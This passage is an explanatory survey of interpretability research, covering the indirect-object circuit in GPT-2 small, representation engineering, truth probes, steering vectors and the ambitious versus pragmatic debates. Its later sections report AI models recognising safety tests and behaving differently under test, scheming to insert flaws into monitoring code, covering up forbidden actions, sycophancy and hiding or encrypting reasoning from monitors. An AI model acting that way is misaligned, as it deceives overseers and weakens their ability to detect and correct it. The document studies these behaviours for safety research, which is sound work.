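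Nanda co-wrote this research and could be expected to rate it highly. But Saphra and Wiegreffe, who are otherwise sceptical of the community's claims to novelty, also say that it went beyond earlier efforts and excited NLP researchers, and that the circuit approach has since influenced work in NLP. So although the complaints are right about several methods, they don't show that the community only repeated what others had done.

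### Had anyone forgotten the earlier work?

Abbott's theory predicts that a discipline will forget old ideas, often over about a generation, and then treat them as new. The history of interpretability looks similar at first. When activation patching resurfaced, it was credited to the wrong inventor, and the newcomers used their own vocabulary.

The earlier work was too recent to have been forgotten, however. The paper that Nanda credited with activation patching appeared only two years after the technique was first used. The people who had done the earlier work were still publishing and running a popular workshop, and they recognised their ideas and complained. The newcomers had never known the work because they had trained in other fields and read other literature. This happens whenever people enter a field from outside, and it does not depend on a cycle of defeat and return.

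Some mechanistic interpretability researchers knew their predecessors' work. Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that others had already suggested two of their three main claims: that networks contain meaningful features, and that similar features form in different networks. They also noted that the problem of neurons with several meanings was essentially the one that researchers on "disentangled" representations were studying. Because they credited this work, these ideas do not count as rediscoveries.

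The whole field could have forgotten the NLP work that its founders had missed. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on them would have learned a history of the field that left out the NLP work, and might have passed it on. But the complaints came within a couple of years, and the community took up at least some of the older methods under their original names. Nanda, whose guide had classed probing as non-mechanistic, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

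This division gives Abbott's theory little support on the test of rediscovery. The return of old arguments fits the theory better than the return of old methods does. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic researchers have repeated earlier NLP debates, such as correlation versus causation and simple features versus complex subnetworks, though many of them had not followed those debates. But a simpler explanation is that two groups can reach the same argument separately by working on the same problem, since anyone who reads information out of a network has to ask whether the network uses it.

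### How far the communities had merged by 2026

The name "mechanistic" spread to NLP researchers before the two communities mixed. By 2024 many NLP researchers were using it for their own work, partly because it interested students and funders. Mechanistic workshops often invited established NLP researchers to speak, but there was less movement in the other direction. In a talk that November, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that members of the mechanistic community still rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite invitations. The communities' interests also still differed somewhat, with NLP researchers making more use of linguistics and of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines.

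Joint work became more visible over the next two years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent safety organisations as well as from Harvard and MIT. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, including Saphra and Elazar, treats the probing research of 2016 to 2019, and even neural network studies from the 1980s, as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability. Its authors write that scattered research communities have increasingly converged under the term, but they chose to work together, so they may overstate how complete the convergence is.

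The term spread more slowly in academic journals. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for publications from 2024, they found 960 on "interpretable machine learning" but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with machine learning. The second figure understates the amount of research, because much of it appeared on blogs and some authors did related work without using the term. But it suggests that the term's broad cultural meaning had not reached everyone. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report that many researchers now class probing as a mechanistic method.

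Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose narrowing the word "mechanistic" to explanations that are causal and falsifiable and that describe what actually happens inside the model. Like Olah in 2020, they want to separate mechanistic interpretability from other approaches, but their definition would include an NLP researcher's intervention while excluding an SAE feature that a mechanistic researcher hasn't verified.

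## How do bottom-up and top-down methods differ?

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023) divided interpretability into bottom-up and top-down methods. It classed mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up, because that approach builds explanations from neurons and circuits, and offered a top-down alternative that starts from concepts.

### Bottom-up: a circuit for names

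A standard example of bottom-up work explains one narrow skill of GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The team filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how strongly the model preferred the right name:

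F = score("Mary") − score("John")

These scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. F averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 small does something similar, the team looked for which of its attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, mattered for the task. They prepared a second set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these sentences, so they contain no information about which name is the answer. Replacing a head's activations with those from the second set therefore removes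 any information the head carried about which name was right.

In ordinary activation patching, such a replacement can affect every later component. To separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads, the team developed path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen connections. Working backwards from the output, they found that three late heads, which they called name movers, directly raised the score of the right name. On average, these heads placed 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary", and they seemed to copy it. To check this, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

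Next, the team searched for heads that control where the name movers attend, then for the heads that supply information to those heads. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use this record, at the second "John", to locate the first |
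| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers stop working |

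Some of this was unexpected. Researchers knew that induction heads copy text, but here the heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". The negative name movers push the model away from the right answer, and the team could only speculate that these heads reduce the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

### How complete was the circuit?

The team tested the circuit by running it alone, replacing the activations of all other heads with their averages over the three-name sentences. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may depend on a head's usual output. The circuit's F was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87 per cent of the performance.

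A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, a researcher who finds one copy can reproduce the behaviour perfectly while missing the other. Something similar happened with the name movers. When the team disabled all three, F fell by only 5 per cent because the backup heads took over.

The team therefore required the circuit C and the full model M to stay similar under damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, they removed K from both and compared the results:

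incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This gap should be small for every K, but 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets. The team tested random sets, then whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the largest gap by adding one head at a time. This produced a gap of 3.09, almost the size of the original preference for the right name, so the circuit failed the hardest test. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads reproduced the behaviour about as well. It did worse on the easier completeness tests and about equally badly on the hardest.

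The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The team admitted that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit. They had also studied only attention heads. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all of them left the model unable to do the task, so the MLPs contribute something that the circuit leaves out.

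### Top-down: a direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues' basic method is linear artificial tomography, or LAT, a name that alludes to brain scanning. To find a direction for honesty, they took a set of true statements and put each into two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. They cut each statement off after every token in turn and saved the activation at that point. Each pair of activations gives a difference,

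dᵢ = h(honest, i) − h(dishonest, i)

The text of the statement is the same in both prompts, so most of what it contributes to the activations should cancel out. The researchers then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. That direction is the unit vector v that maximises

(d₁ · v)² + (d₂ · v)² + (d₃ · v)² + …

PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors. Here, the average difference between honest and dishonest activations is close to the direction the researchers want, so subtracting it would remove the signal they need. They instead reverse the sign of every other difference, which brings the average near zero and leaves the squares unchanged. The squares are the same whichever end of v represents honesty, so the researchers use a few labelled examples to identify that end and to choose the best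 layer. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find a direction.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares this method with two similar ones, one that subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another and one that averages over many pairs of prompts.

Representation engineering uses v for both reading and control. For reading, it scores an activation h by the dot product h · v. The honesty direction distinguished instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty in new examples over 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also built a lie detector by summing the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one story, a student with a D− had a strong incentive to lie, and the detector responded when the model had the student claim a B+.

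For control, the researchers add v to the activations, subtract it, or delete the part of each activation that lies along it. They also proposed a conditional version,

h̃ = h + sign(h · v) v

which pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans. All of these use the same v for every input. A contrast vector is more flexible, because the researchers compute a new difference for each input by running the model with both prompts. This takes over three times as much computation. To avoid the cost, they also trained small additional weight matrices to produce a similar shift, a method they named LoRRA.

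### What the 2023 results showed

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. Standard scoring counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat.

| Method | 7 billion | 13 billion |
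|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of an earlier steering method | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed honesty direction | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

The larger model gained 18.1 points, which set a record in 2023 and brought it close to the much larger GPT-4. These models are now several generations old. The fixed direction, which best matches the idea that a model has one direction for honesty, produced the smallest gains of the three new methods.

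In another experiment, the researchers used a truthfulness direction to choose among the answers, without changing the activations. The 70-billion-weight model's score rose from 29.9 to 69.8 per cent. They concluded that models often have an internal concept of the truth and give a different answer anyway. But when they asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2 per cent. The 13-billion-weight model scored 50.3 per cent when asked, slightly higher than it did with one of the three LAT versions. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking about truth instead of probability, which did not require access to the activations.

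### Two views of the brain

Zou and colleagues took their contrast from a 2021 neuroscience article in which David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two views of cognition. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing the connections between nerve cells, and the Sherringtonian view is that thinking can be explained in the same way, through particular neurons and the signals they exchange. John Hopfield showed how computation can emerge from a whole network. The Hopfieldian view treats the joint activity of many neurons as a point in a space, and explains thinking by how that point moves.

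The difference is clear in experiments where monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. A Sherringtonian might say that some neurons detect motion and send signals to others, which add up the evidence until they reach a threshold. A Hopfieldian would point out that many neurons in the second group don't add up evidence individually, although this accumulation appears in their combined activity. The Hopfieldian would then describe how the state of the population moves towards one choice or the other.

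Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians agree that neurons carry out the computation and that information can be spread across many of them. They disagree about whether the main explanation should be about individual neurons or the representational space. A Hopfieldian explains thinking in terms of the space, and uses individual neurons to help explain why the space has its shape. Some neuroscientists hope to combine the two views. Barack and Krakauer both spoke at a 2023 session of the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference titled *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*.

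The analogy between neuroscience and AI is loose. The circuit for names consists of attention heads, each of which reads and writes whole vectors, so its parts are already larger than neurons. Neuroscientists also have a practical reason to study populations, because they can usually record only a small sample of an animal's neurons, whereas interpretability researchers can read every activation in a model.

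### Had anyone done this before?

Zou and colleagues wrote that the Hopfieldian view had no analogue in machine learning, which helps explain Yonatan Belinkov's complaint that their paper neglected earlier research. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the neglected research included direct precedents and better baselines. In their history, NLP researchers were doing arithmetic with word vectors in 2013, later compared the geometry of whole layers, and were using steering vectors by 2022. None of this work treated single neurons as the main unit of explanation.

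The paper cites some earlier research only briefly, including Belinkov's own review of probes and Elazar's deletion experiments. Part of its contribution was to combine existing ideas. The forum post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* credits it with using detection and control to check each other. The post also credits it with showing, in more cases than before, that researchers can find a direction without labelled data if the concept is the main difference between their examples. As with activation patching, the predecessors were still active, so this is weak evidence of rediscovery in Abbott's sense.

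### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (May 2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that developers should spend less on mechanistic work and start from higher-level properties. Hendrycks had co-written the representation engineering paper, so he had a stake in the top-down approach.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument starts from the premise that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections and the whole has properties that the parts lack. Few researchers would dispute this, but they disagree about how discouraging it is. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) responds to the general claim that complexity rules out useful explanations, though it doesn't name Hendrycks and Hiscott. It argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that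 people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain.

The next premise is that scientists understand complex systems by studying them at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, use equations for how pressure, heat and wind change the weather instead of following every molecule in the atmosphere. Those equations still describe mechanisms, whereas a direction for honesty shows where a model represents honesty but not how the model computes it or what later layers do with it. The comparison with meteorology supports looking for mechanisms larger than a neuron at least as well as it supports representation engineering.

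Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a useful explanation has to be short. A modern model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. Any summary that short will omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The circuit for names shows the problem, since accounting for one kind of sentence in a small model took 26 heads and the account was still incomplete. But representation engineering compresses much more, reducing honesty to one vector per layer, so the same argument suggests that it will miss even more unusual cases.

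Their last premise is that a model's organisation matters more than its components, because models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. Zou and colleagues call such findings incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. The backup name movers are a small-scale counterexample, since disabling three heads changed little because others took over, and researchers discovered this by studying individual heads. Redundancy makes circuits harder to find, but studying components can still reveal how it works.

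From these premises, Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that developers can make models safer by measuring and changing representations directly, even if nobody ever understands the mechanisms. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also think that studying a system piece by piece can fail to explain how it works as a whole. But they criticise other explainable AI methods for this and recommend mechanistic interpretability instead, because they think safety requires understanding how the whole system functions. The two pairs therefore disagree about whether safety needs explanations or only reliable ways to detect and change behaviour.

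### The argument from the track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also claim that over a decade of interpretability research has produced roughly no returns. One of their examples is that saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. This is a serious failure, but it does not count against mechanistic interpretability, which began as an alternative to saliency maps. They don't discuss induction heads, which researchers have found in many models.

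Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence from language models is more relevant. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give SAEs lower priority after disappointing practical tests.

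Potts disagrees that interpretability has been useless, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. But Potts concedes that interpretability still lacks a success story in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or identified the activations responsible. This counts against top-down methods too, since they should be able to detect high-level properties like sycophancy.

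Participants in a forum discussion, *SAE vs. RepE*, questioned whether researchers have to choose between the two approaches. One argued that both could be valuable and pointed to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. Another wanted researchers to keep looking for a method that finds all of a model's features, but warned that SAEs don't separate them cleanly. In one of Anthropic's experiments, replacing "Texas" with "China" had required multiplying the Texas features by −2. If the features were cleanly separated, setting them to zero should have been enough.

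### Does a direction track the concept or a correlate?

The main objection to top-down methods is that a direction found for a concept may instead track something that often accompanies it. To check for this, Zou and colleagues recommended testing whether the direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether restoring it repairs the damage. When they compared ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is, logistic regression gave the most accurate predictions, but adding the resulting direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Their detector for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

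Researchers have since tested truth directions on statements unlike those used to find them. They often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the probe almost always scores false statements higher than true ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on the original kind of statement, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions.

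A probe that had learned whether two things belong together would make this mistake, because Paris and France belong together both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the same training data can produce a probe that tracks a correlate of truth at one depth and something closer to truth at another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that whether a probe works on negated statements also depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

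Truth directions can also differ between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles, though by a loose standard that includes any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (an angle of more than 60 degrees). It also found that probes worked on a new task only if that task's direction was similar to the one they had learned.

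Results from Llama-3.3-70B suggest that both sides are partly right. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells people what they want to hear. Probes trained on lies in scenarios that inverted the usual expectations scored only about 0.28 on the five types. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. The model therefore has directions that track truth quite generally, as Zou and colleagues believed, but researchers may miss them if they use only one kind of lie. Sycophancy was also closer to the other types in base models than in chat models, so a developer who trains a model further may have to find its directions again.

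Steering raises additional problems. Braun and colleagues found that 29 to 43 per cent of inputs moved in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, it was around half. Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this as

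agreement = average of (dᵢ · v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

and finds that both agreement and a clear separation between the two groups of activations predict success. Researchers can calculate both before they steer anything, so some of the failures are avoidable.

A direction can also detect a concept correctly but fail to steer the model towards it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that systematically suppress the concept they detect when researchers add them to the activations. Conversely, successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found the direction the model normally uses, because several directions can produce the same behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers learned vectors that made a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as London. The obvious candidate, the average activation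 for London minus the activation for the codename, also worked well in early layers, but the learned vectors barely resembled it. Training again with a different random seed also gave noticeably different vectors.

### Where do sparse autoencoders belong?

SAEs are hard to classify as either bottom-up or top-down. Their features are directions across many neurons, as in top-down work, but researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) contrasts splitting a network into individual units with studying activity across a population of neurons. An SAE does both, because it splits activations into directions that span the population.

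| Method | Researchers start with | They study | They obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit for names | A task | Attention heads and their connections | An account of the steps |
| Representation engineering | A concept | Directions across many neurons | A direction for the concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations | Directions across many neurons | Many unnamed features |

Researchers classify sparse autoencoders (SAEs) differently. Hendrycks and Hiscott count them as a failed mechanistic method, while *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, lists them beside linear artificial tomography as "representation-based techniques". *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes representation engineering as directly manipulating a model's internal representations,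 which would include amplifying an SAE feature.

LAT often works without labels too, so their absence does not determine whether a method is bottom-up or top-down. But LAT's prompts specify a concept in advance, whereas training an SAE does not start from a concept and is therefore not top-down. Whether it is bottom-up depends on whether features count as components of the model. Researchers treat them as components when they connect features into circuits or use them to study a known mechanism. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the cases of the indirect object task that GPT-2 small gets wrong. But a researcher who searches a list of SAE features for honesty and amplifies the one that fits is working top-down, because the search started from a concept.

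A reader who replied to Hendrycks and Hiscott described another mixture of the two methods. The reader's team studied a small Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, and found that removing 13 of 15 SAE features one at a time had almost no effect. The team then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had effects two to seven times as large as the best single feature. This is one unreviewed comment, but it shows how researchers can start with a mechanistic tool and end up studying populations of features.

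The names also overlap now. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) presents representation steering as a pragmatic branch of mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues cover representation engineering, probes and SAEs in one survey of the mechanistic field. This seems to support Abbott's theory, which predicts that labels change with the comparison. But most of the confusion about SAEs ends once researchers say what they started with and what they studied, which suggests that "bottom-up" and "top-down" each combine two separate questions.

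## What do the ambitious and pragmatic positions claim?

Researchers also have to decide how much of a model they need to understand, whether they start from components or from concepts. Ambitious researchers aim for a near-complete account, while pragmatic ones accept partial understanding if it helps make models safe. Supporters of both positions published their arguments in the first week of December 2025. A year later, Anthropic's team, which had long pursued the ambitious goal, announced that its priorities had changed too.

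### The ambitious argument

The ambitious programme began with Chris Olah's group, which hoped to reverse-engineer a network's weights the way an engineer works out what a compiled program does. Superposition made this difficult. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the group's work on superposition as a foundation, and scaling up to large models as the problem to tackle next.

Leo Gao of OpenAI restated the case two years later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao was giving a personal opinion and did not speak for OpenAI's whole interpretability team.

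1. Some dangerous properties of a model are hard to distinguish from harmless ones by watching its behaviour.
2. Future AI systems will probably look very different from current ones, so safety methods need to keep working when models change, or at least give warning before they fail.
3. People can judge when a method will fail only if they understand why it works.
4. Researchers can measure their progress towards full understanding, and they have plenty of room to improve.
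5. Some researchers should therefore aim for full understanding, even though it may prove impossible.

Gao's example of a dangerous property is scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goal. To explain why looking inside a model would help, Gao compares two ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values while the program runs, but each run reveals little, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. With a debugger, the programmer can pause the program and inspect everything, which often exposes several wrong assumptions at once.

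Gao's example for the third premise also comes from software. People sometimes repair a broken program by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off until it works. Because they don't know what they fixed, they can't tell which future change will break it again. Gao thinks a safety method that works for unknown reasons has the same problem.

Gao does not quite claim that partial understanding can never rule out hidden failures, but the backup heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for names show why someone might. A researcher who knew only about the three name movers would have wrongly expected the model to fail without them. A partial explanation covers only the parts that someone has examined, and the failure may come from the rest.

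### How Gao would measure understanding

Critics often complain that nobody can tell whether ambitious work is making progress. Gao responds with two measures, one for features and one for circuits.

The measure for features tests whether a description in words is correct. Suppose someone describes a feature as "active on French text about food". A person or another language model uses the description to predict how strongly the feature fires at each token, and researchers replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the description has captured what matters about the feature.

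The measure for circuits tests whether the components researchers have identified are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao suggests using causal scrubbing or a successor to it. Researchers first state which differences between inputs should matter at each point in the circuit, then swap in activations from other inputs that differ only in ways their explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should not change.

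A common way to score a substitution of either kind is the share of performance that survives it:

share recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal prediction error, L̂ is its error after the substitution, and L₀ is its error when researchers remove the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 5.0, the explanation recovers 90 per cent of the performance.

Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures anyone has thought of, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make progress by moving to stricter ones. This creates an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit that passed an easier one. Gao argues that the field should therefore give much more credit for rigour. Nobody has a watertight definition of full understanding, but Gao points out that the same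 is true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and companies have still made very rapid progress towards it.

Gao proposes working up to large models from small ones. He thinks researchers could produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would teach them how to do the same for GPT-2. They might find patterns that recur throughout a model and use them to make their methods more efficient. For this reason, Gao values methods that could never run on the largest models, including those in the OpenAI team's own work on networks with very few connections.

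### The pragmatic argument

A few days earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering. They argued from different premises.

1. The team does interpretability research because it wants the arrival of AGI to go well, and understanding a model is valuable to the extent that it helps.
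2. Researchers easily fool themselves about whether their work is succeeding, so they need objective tasks that can show them to be wrong.
3. Partial understanding is already enough to help with some important safety problems.
4. Near-complete understanding still looks far out of reach.
5. The team should therefore work on safety problems that it can study in today's models and where its skills add the most.

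The case that most impressed the team came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to recognise safety tests and behaved better during them. Researchers partly corrected for this by subtracting a single steering vector, without needing to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the tools of ambitious reverse-engineering were no use for this problem.

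The second premise came from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it worked on for much of 2024. At first, the team judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a few features. The error shrank, but the team could not say how small it had to be, or what a smaller error would let anyone do with an SAE. The team felt it learned much more when it applied SAEs to a specific task and compared them with other methods.

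The DeepMind team disagrees here with Gao, who also measures how well an explanation reproduces a model. Gao treats a rising score on a strict measure as progress, while the DeepMind team would ask what the higher score lets anyone do. If an explanation recovers 90 per cent of a model's performance, a rare and dangerous behaviour could easily be in the other 10 per cent.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

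Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind call their ultimate goal a North Star. One example is making future models act during a test as they would in real use. Nobody can check this yet because those models don't exist, so the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the later goal. In this example, the proxy might be stopping a current model from treating a test as a test. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make them more confident about the North Star, and they need another proxy if it wouldn't.

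Nanda says the team chooses projects by starting with everything that might help AGI go well and keeping what seems essential. It then selects the problems for which interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, and from those, the ones it can study on existing models. The comparative advantage test can include work that wouldn't count as interpretability. People who have spent years studying the internals of neural networks know how to work with activations, come up with explanations that nobody expected, and avoid the many ways an experiment on a model can mislead. They can use these skills on problems that involve no reverse-engineering. Nanda and colleagues say that their proposal is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and that they don't much mind what their team is called.

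The team also tries simple methods first, a rule that Google DeepMind's summary of the post calls "method minimalism". Researchers start with prompting, steering vectors, probes and reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). They add complexity or invent a new method only after these fail. If an elaborate method has never been compared with a simple one, it may have worked because the task was easy.

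Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, without a task in mind, preferably in a setting likely to be useful, such as the transcripts Google's Gemini 3 produced during training. The team aims to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that would test whether they have found something true and useful. If there is none, they change approach or drop the problem.

### Explaining one suspicious act

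Ambitious researchers have sometimes hoped to show that a model contains no deception anywhere. Google DeepMind's companion post proposes a smaller goal, "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Its example is a model that puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, either because it was scheming or because it was confused. If it was scheming, the developer has to raise the alarm and deal with the cause, which will require evidence strong enough to justify drastic action to other people. If it was confused, the developer should still take precautions, but raising the alarm would be a mistake.

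The smaller goal is easier for a logical reason. To show that a model is safe, researchers have to establish something about every situation it might meet, and a single exception refutes them. To explain one act, they only have to compare a few explanations of it. Bayes' rule gives the form of the comparison:

new odds of scheming = old odds × P(evidence | scheming) / P(evidence | confusion)

In an invented example, investigators begin by thinking confusion nine times as likely as scheming. They find that the model's activations represented the monitoring code as an obstacle just before it wrote the flaw, and judge this 30 times as likely if the model was scheming than if it was confused. The odds of scheming become 30 to 9, a probability of about 77 per cent. That may be too low to justify withdrawing the model, so they would look for more evidence, but they reached this estimate without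 knowing how the model behaves on any other input.

The calculation depends on the figure of 30, which investigators can estimate well only if they know how often their tools mislead them. The companion post concedes that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. The DeepMind team chose goals that suit these strengths. Besides investigating single acts, it wants to build probes that use little enough compute to monitor a model all the time, find out what a safety technique has changed inside a model, and influence what models learn during training.

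### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how they interact to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

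One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way of catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. White-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations, could catch reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Another reason is that some models have already attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and the people who investigate such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

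For these reasons, the team's two main safety priorities are to detect misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its root causes. Tracing the causes can involve changing the context, rerunning the model from the same point, and searching for the components responsible. Lindsey reports early progress in using AI agents for the search.

The team is also keeping some basic science on model cognition (how a model organises and uses its internal concepts) and generalisation (how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations). Anthropic's recent work on cognition includes a study of emotion vectors and another that found a kind of workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. Such research describes a model at a higher level than single components, so the team can keep it without continuing the old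 programme of decomposition.

Lindsey is cautious about the tools. Researchers have found it difficult to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms. They have had more success translating activations into ordinary language, and Anthropic now uses monitors built on these translations in production. But white-box methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence, so for now they are a second check that may catch what a reader of the model's output would miss. A particular hazard is that a translation can read well and still describe something that the activations don't contain.

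### Can proxy tasks mislead?

A method could succeed on every proxy task today and fail on a later model that is better at deception. Gao expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually, and thinks their users are just hoping that the methods last long enough. Commenters on Gao's post argued that selection could cause this, because developers who use a signal from the activations to decide which models to keep will tend to keep models whose bad reasoning doesn't set it off. In the worst case, one commenter wrote, a model might encrypt its thoughts so that overseers couldn't read any of them. Investigating suspicious acts could also fail, because it can only begin once someone notices one, and a model that schemes well may never do anything noticeably suspicious.

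The DeepMind team accepts part of this. It writes in its companion post that enough pressure in training will break any method that uses a model's internals to shape what it learns. The team hopes that such methods have different weaknesses from behavioural tests, so that a model that evades one kind of check may still be caught by the other. Developers can also make a signal last longer by using it only to choose between finished models, rather than training on it directly. Proxies have also improved as models have, since a model that recognises safety tests is a better stand-in for a future deceptive model than anything researchers could study a few years ago.

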